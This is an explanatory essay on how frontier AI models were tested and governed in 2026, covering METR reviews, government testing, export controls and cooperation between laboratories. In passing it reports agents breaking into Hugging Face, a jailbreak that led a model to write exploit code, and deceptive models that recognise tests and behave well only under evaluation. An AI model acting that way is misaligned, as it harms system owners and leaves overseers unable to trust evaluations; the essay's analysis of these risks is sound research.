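METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports on its models' risks for a year before it began working inside the company. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic sent METR drafts with and without the redactions and answered questions in writing and in conversation. METR judged those redactions justified on balance. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR lists evidence that includes five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic was due to revise the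 report METR was commenting on, so METR (2026) published both its original and updated opinions, with an appendix on the differences.

METR also ran a joint exercise in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement places little burden on a developer and helps readers judge how far they can rely on the public text.

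METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, assessed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which will become less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic's safeguards and training contributed much less to METR's judgment. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

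Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of this but could not show them the examples.

Redaction went further in METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. He adds that the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a sceptic would most want to check. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons, since a list of its bottlenecks would help a competitor.

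### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator depends on a lab's employees being willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

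The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because OpenAI could regard the way someone shared information with METR as a breach of its policies while the person who shared it regarded it as ordinary work with an evaluator. Nobody outside can check what the three passed on or whether OpenAI had authorised METR to receive it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the dismissals as a sign of how risky self-policing is. Whatever the facts, an OpenAI employee who is thinking of speaking frankly to an assessor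 now has to consider that the three researchers were dismissed. The approved lists in the November agreements protect the people on them by making it clearer who may talk, but they do not cover anyone else.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators produce useful results once companies have given them access. One difficulty is that a test covers only the situations in it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings that researchers tried. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests for deception work well on three released models, its evidence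 will cover only those tests on those three models, and the next model may be different.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. How much this matters depends on how often the test would miss a dangerous model. Call that chance m, let r be the probability before the test that the model is dangerous, and assume that a safe model always passes. After a pass,

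P(dangerous | pass) = r × m / (r × m + 1 − r)

Suppose r is 10%. If the test misses one dangerous model in five (m = 20%), a pass lowers the probability to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in them, m rises to 60% and a pass lowers the probability only to about 6%. If it recognises every test, it always passes, and a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

Access helps when it lowers m, for example by letting evaluators read a model's raw reasoning or study how it behaved in real work, but someone has to read all this material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three outside researchers investigated and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages. Three people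 working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven minutes for each agent. The researchers handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) would like more testing to rely on public, standardised tools. Anyone could then repeat a test, so people would not have to trust evaluators as much. But no arrangement avoids every problem, because developers can train on a public test and outsiders have to take a secret one on trust. Access also still matters. METR based its low opinion of Anthropic's monitoring on examples that nobody outside the company would otherwise have seen.

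### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has also shared an unreleased model for defence rather than evaluation. In April 2026, about forty companies received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in their own software. Anthropic had held the model back from the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack computers.

Glasswing fits the customs of computer security much better than GPT-2 did, because a program's maker can usually repair its flaws. A few months' head start helps a lot if the maker can work quickly enough.

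It is uncertain how much of a head start the companies needed. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them. This supports keeping the model from attackers, who need to exploit a flaw to profit from it. It is weaker evidence that defenders gained a great deal, because they mainly need to find and fix flaws, although a working attack helps show which ones are urgent.

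Fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws listed in the ledger as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were listed as fixed. If the fixes were spread evenly over the seven months since April, the rest would take about thirteen years at the same pace. The pace will surely change, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet list as fixed. But a model can report flaws much faster than people can check the reports, write fixes and make sure the fixes don't break anything else.

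Anthropic decided who got the model, without an outside board of the kind Stanford's researchers had proposed. Organisations outside the group still benefited if they used software from a company inside it, because they would receive the repairs in ordinary updates. Those that had written their own software, or relied on a small supplier outside the group, gained much less. They had to wait until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Even then, Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Such filters can easily hamper honest defenders, because someone checking their own program for weaknesses may type much the same request as someone planning to break into it.

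## Governments as testers of unreleased models

None of OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 scheme was a government agency. By the summer of 2026, American agencies were testing unreleased models from several large companies, and for a few weeks they also had a say in which customers could use the newest ones. Governments can test models using secret knowledge that private evaluators usually cannot use, and they have legal powers over the companies whose models they test.

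### From promises to agreements

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. The promise did not make the government one of the testers. That October, President Biden issued an order requiring companies to share their safety test results with the government, but not the models themselves. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

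Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes in 2023 to test models themselves. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 to distance it from regulation, but its main work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

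The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, but not with Meta. By then it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI tests models with their developers' agreement, and no federal law requires developers to take part. The centre has no permanent basis in law, and politics can affect its staffing. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

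NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers give CAISI their models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. CAISI can test the models again after release.

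The agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST gives no example of how this could help, but suppose a model gives advice on making a nerve agent. A private evaluator has to judge the advice by published chemistry, whereas a government chemist may be able to compare it with secret records. But the chemist may not be free to tell the company which part of the answer was dangerous, even though the company has to fix the model.

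In return, the company mainly gets information about its model's weaknesses, which it can use to make voluntary improvements. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for openness about the tests.

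By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased advanced models, but the total seems to include tests done after release. NIST did not list the models or publish a breakdown, so the total is better evidence of CAISI's activity than of its results.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the White House began to consider a larger role. An early draft of an executive order would have required review before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while companies wanted 14. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist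 and former AI adviser to Trump, called the president to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China. On 2 June, Trump signed a voluntary version with a 30-day limit.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a secret benchmark of how well models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

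Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 in the European code of practice, but 30 days is the upper limit. A developer that offered three days would still meet the order's terms.

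The order also states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. This does not limit the government's other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export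 controls on a particular frontier model.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, not a government test. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tried.

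CAISI then tested Fable 5's old safeguards and a new filter that Anthropic had built with the government's help. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

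Government pressure changed a model's safeguards. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the change probably did not make anyone much safer, because an attacker could have used a weaker model instead. Programmers also now face more false alarms.

OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6, a model family whose flagship is Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told it who they were. It also said that this kind of restricted access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders against cyberattacks. About 20 partners had access at first, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth"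 in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The general release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

This is the clearest case of a government evaluation delaying a release, but neither side has published the concerns or what OpenAI changed. The delay may have prevented some harm, or the reviewers may have found nothing that OpenAI's own testers had missed. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's. But the government had just taken a rival's product off the market, which must have made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse.

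Officials spoke as though their role went beyond giving advice. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In his letter lifting the export controls, he noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of future models (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Anthropic separately promised early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for the tests.

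### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it around 1 August, and the White House invited companies to a meeting about it but did not publish the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, adds that the framework covers only proprietary models. If so, it leaves out models with downloadable weights, which developers cannot take back once others have copies.

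Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to see government records unless an exemption applies. The group sued four agencies on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products and which customers get them.

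The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the letter and its list of records, reports that the agencies found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that the government withheld them all. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft of the executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and claimed exemptions for commercial secrets and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement over the documents in September.

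The other 28 records on the list are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the partners cleared to use a covered model early. The government said these names came from confidential customer lists it had received. Companies apparently submit their customers' names, and officials clear some of them. Stanford's researchers had wanted a neutral board to choose who gets early access, but here government officials help choose, and they publish neither the criteria nor the names.

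Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from a public benchmark which exploits the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. The case for hiding the framework is weaker. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Its rules about confidentiality and deadlines would presumably help an attacker very little.

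The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, so that a company the government turned down could at least see which requirement it had failed.

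### Britain's place in the queue

AISI also depends on developers' consent. It had routinely tested new models before their release, but Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

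Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted time to secure American systems first.

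ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* opens with the claim that AISI "won't be granted access". According to Politico, the request was for a delay, not a ban, but a delay may still prevent AISI from testing a model before release. If the American agencies took 30 days and AISI then took 20 working days, the two tests would take about eight weeks, compared with a little over four if they ran at the same time, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to launch after the first test.

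A second tester is useful because it may catch faults the first one misses. If each institute has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault, and they miss faults independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. The true benefit is smaller, since the two probably use similar methods and overlook some of the same faults. But Britain has no obvious way to insist on testing a model, because the companies are American and AISI's access depends on their goodwill.

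### What the law requires in Europe and the American states

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

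These evaluators can be private organisations, so a developer can follow the code without showing its model to any government before release. The AI Act separately gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to evaluate a model itself, for instance when a company's documents leave doubt about whether it complies, but the developer does not have to wait for this evaluation before releasing the model.

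California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not testing. A large developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian approach. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a draft federal bill from 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, so either law could lose force.

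### Whether testing should be compulsory

A voluntary scheme mostly tests models from willing developers, and a developer that suspects its model would do badly has the most reason to decline. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American framework may leave gaps if major developers don't take part, if few models count as covered, or if 30 days is too short. Some members of Congress want to require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, goes further and wants the government to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

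Anthropic, too, asked for binding rules after its dispute with the government, provided they apply equally to all frontier developers. It had lost 19 days of sales under an order it could hardly have predicted, and with a written rule it would have known beforehand what it had to show. Large companies can also bear the cost of a fixed procedure more easily than small ones, so their support for such rules should be treated with some caution.

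The most serious objection is that officials could use such a power against companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this fear even about the voluntary order, because it gives the government a role in choosing partners. The fear has some basis, since the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

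Capacity is another difficulty. If a law covered twelve developers, each with four significant models a year, CAISI would have to carry out 48 evaluations annually, about twice its rate up to May 2026. It would need more staff or have to test each model less thoroughly. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems would give attackers a new target.

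Much of the objection is to officials' power to stop a release, but a law could require testing without granting that power. For example, a developer might have to submit a model 30 days before release and be free to release it after that, while the agency would have to publish a summary of its findings. This would not satisfy Aguirre, since a company could still release a model after a bad result, although the result would be public. Under the 2026 arrangement, which is nearly the opposite, a company may decline the test, but the government can still keep its model from customers for reasons that outsiders cannot examine.

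## What competing laboratories tell and show one another

AI companies that let evaluators and government agencies test an unreleased model seldom show it to a competitor. A competitor's staff would in some ways make excellent testers, because they train similar models, know the usual faults and have the computers for large experiments. But they could also gain the most from what they learned.

### Reasons to keep a model from rivals

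Laboratories treat even basic measurements of their models as trade secrets. When OpenAI published some in November 2026, Hindustan Times called the step unusual in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Giving a rival access to the model itself would reveal more, such as which problems the developer has solved and how far ahead the developer is. The rival could also train its own model on the replies. A contract can forbid this, but it is hard to prove that a laboratory trained on particular replies.

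A surprise launch has commercial value as well. A company that sees a competitor's model a month early can bring forward its own announcement or cut its prices. OpenAI timed its public comments on GPT-2 partly to frame the subject before Google could.

These worries apply less to METR or a government agency, because neither sells a competing model. Exchanges between competitors also carry a legal risk, even when both sides are willing.

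### What competition law allows

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen ways AI developers might cooperate and concluded that several could infringe Article 101.

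Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings a benefit such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of that benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A safety agreement might pass this test, but the companies have to judge that for themselves, and a regulator or court may disagree years later.

Much depends on what the companies exchange. In 2014 the American competition authorities issued a statement on cybersecurity, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends as a model for AI. The authorities thought that well-designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to cause problems. They distinguished it from sharing prices, output, costs or strategic plans. Mondaq adds that the statement does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate their pace of development,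 their models' abilities or the timing of releases. Applied to AI laboratories, the distinction looks roughly like this:

| What one laboratory tells another | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that gets round several models' safeguards | Low | Each can repair its own model and still compete |
| A method for testing dangerous abilities | Low, if each decides what to do with the results | It leaves launches and prices alone |
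| What an unreleased model can do | Uncertain | It may be a warning, but it also reveals a future product |
| A planned launch date | High | The other can adjust its own plans |
| Future prices | Very high | It makes price-fixing easy |
| "We will hold ours back if you hold back yours" | High | Customers lose both products |

Suppose two companies have each trained a model that is good at writing computer viruses. If one publicly explains why it is withholding its model, and the other reads this and decides on its own to do the same, they have not made an agreement. They would have made one if they had promised each other by telephone not to launch before June. Such an agreement may make the public safer, but it also keeps customers paying for older products, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these results the companies wanted. Hugging Face's decision in 2019 to wait for OpenAI was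 the safer, independent kind, since there is no record of any contact between them beforehand.

A joint slowdown is the hardest case. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing American law that protects joint research would help only partly.

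The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need an exemption to do so.

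Lehane and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Companies can probably exchange warnings about threats under existing law, but an agreement to slow down is much legally riskier. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq. A company can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration before starting it.

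AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* recounts that in December 2024 the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" in which companies could expect to be left alone. The authorities asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. This uncertainty can discourage lawful cooperation too, because a cautious lawyer may advise against a conversation that no court would punish.

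A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would explicitly protect some exchanges between companies. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says the bill would let them share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The senators had reportedly got their proposal into the annual defence bill by September 2026. The proposal would make warnings safer but, as described, would not cover a joint decision to delay a launch.

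Giving a chosen group access to an unreleased model can raise the same legal question. AI Central cites an analysis arguing that Project Glasswing might breach the Sherman Act, because its members share technical information and have a powerful model that other companies can't get. Anthropic would presumably respond that the members use the model to repair software that many outsiders rely on. No court has ruled on the question.

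### When waiting is worthwhile

The best-known argument for cooperation comes from OpenAI staff. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that because testing takes time and money, a company that tests thoroughly may lose to one that doesn't if being first is valuable. Each company then has a reason to cut its testing, and all of them may end up with riskier models and roughly the same places in the race.

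They represent the choice as a game between two companies, each of which can cooperate or not. In the case of a launch, cooperating could mean waiting until the tests are finished. The numbers here are invented and give the value of each outcome to the first company:

| | The other waits | The other launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | a = 8 | b = 0 |
| **Launch** | c = 6 | d = 3 |

If the first company thinks the other will wait with probability p, it does better by waiting when

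p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

With these numbers, the left side is 8p and the right side is 3p + 3, so the company should wait if p is above 60%. Each company may want to wait but launch anyway because it doubts the other will wait. A believable promise from the other to wait would change its decision.

Now suppose that launching alone is worth 10 instead of 6. The right side becomes 7p + 3, which is larger than 8p for every p. The company should therefore launch no matter what it expects its rival to do, and so should a rival in the same position. Each gets 3, although both would have got 8 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the name for the laboratories' position in July 2026, when they increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary but none felt able to slow down alone.

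Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust in the other side (high p), a large benefit when everyone cooperates (high a), a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (high b), a small gain for one that takes advantage of others (low c), and a heavy shared loss when nobody cooperates (low d). In the first example, raising b from 0 to 2 lowers the trust required from 60% to 33%. Insurance or a customer's promise to wait for the tested product could raise b. Fines and liability for harm reduce c and d.

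Repeated dealings help too. In the second example, a company that launches early gains 2 once. If its rival then refuses ever to wait again, it loses 5 in every later round. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so keeping the agreement pays if

5 × δ/(1 − δ) > 2

which is true when δ is above 2/7, or about 29%. But a company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to think about later rounds. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about very rapid progress. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, since a small shortcut can then change who wins.

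The model leaves out a good deal, including that companies can cooperate to different degrees and that it may be unclear whether one has kept its word. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage in AI, because later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes. If so, companies lose less by waiting than they fear.

Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a price war are also failing to cooperate, but competition law protects price wars because they benefit customers. The law has less reason to protect a race in which companies skip tests and other people bear the harm.

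One recommendation is that companies open up gradually, so that each can see whether the others reciprocate before it reveals more. Other industries have also tried self-regulation. American nuclear operators inspect one another through an industry institute, and researchers generally consider this scheme more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

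### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in July 2023, is the closest thing to the channels between laboratories that OpenAI called for in 2019. In June 2026 its director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data; threats, including who may be trying to break into a model and how; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

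Jailbreaks are well suited to this kind of exchange because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's, and a warning reveals little about future products. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Information about a dangerous ability is more sensitive because it reveals to competitors what a developer's model can do. Such information is also closest to what OpenAI needed to discuss in 2019.

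Sharing is voluntary, and the members' lawyers helped define what the agreement covers. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders don't know how anyone would enforce it. The Forum's published categories cover information about models and do not commit members to lending the models themselves.

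Members also have a commercial reason to use the channel. Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum* cites a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the channel to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that train on their models' replies. All three lose if such copying succeeds, so sharing these methods is weaker evidence of cooperation than a warning that disadvantages its sender.

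The largest American AI companies now mostly know whom to contact at one another about safety problems. A safety team at Anthropic that discovers a jailbreak affecting OpenAI's models has an agreed way to report it. OpenAI had no such route when it was looking for groups copying GPT-2. The Forum's members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, and it would be of little help in finding someone like Connor Leahy. xAI's leader did sign the White House accord of September 2026, along with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reports that the companies promised to meet and establish safety standards. Although the accord is voluntary, Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to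 voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

### The tests of 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to customers, so this was not pre-release sharing. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August, was not included.

Each company used the other's API and kept its own weights. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests.

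OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of the simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. On questions meant to tempt a model into inventing facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

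Each company used tests it had designed while working on its own models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the two. They are more useful for finding faults a developer has missed, since it trains its models against the faults it already looks for. Anthropic also had no commercial reason to test GPT-4o leniently, and OpenAI would quickly have disputed an unfair result.

Trust between the two companies remained limited. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Because customers could already use the released models, exchanging them was a sensible first step of the gradual kind that Askell and colleagues recommend. Exchanging unreleased models would also have required each company to reveal its plans.

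### Limits on capability

By late 2026 the two companies were publishing figures they had previously kept secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories measure progress by perplexity, the same measure that had exposed the faults in Leahy's copy of GPT-2. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × log p(x)

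where n counts tokens (words or pieces of words) and lower scores are still better. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the average uncertainty fell from about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. Pachocki expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

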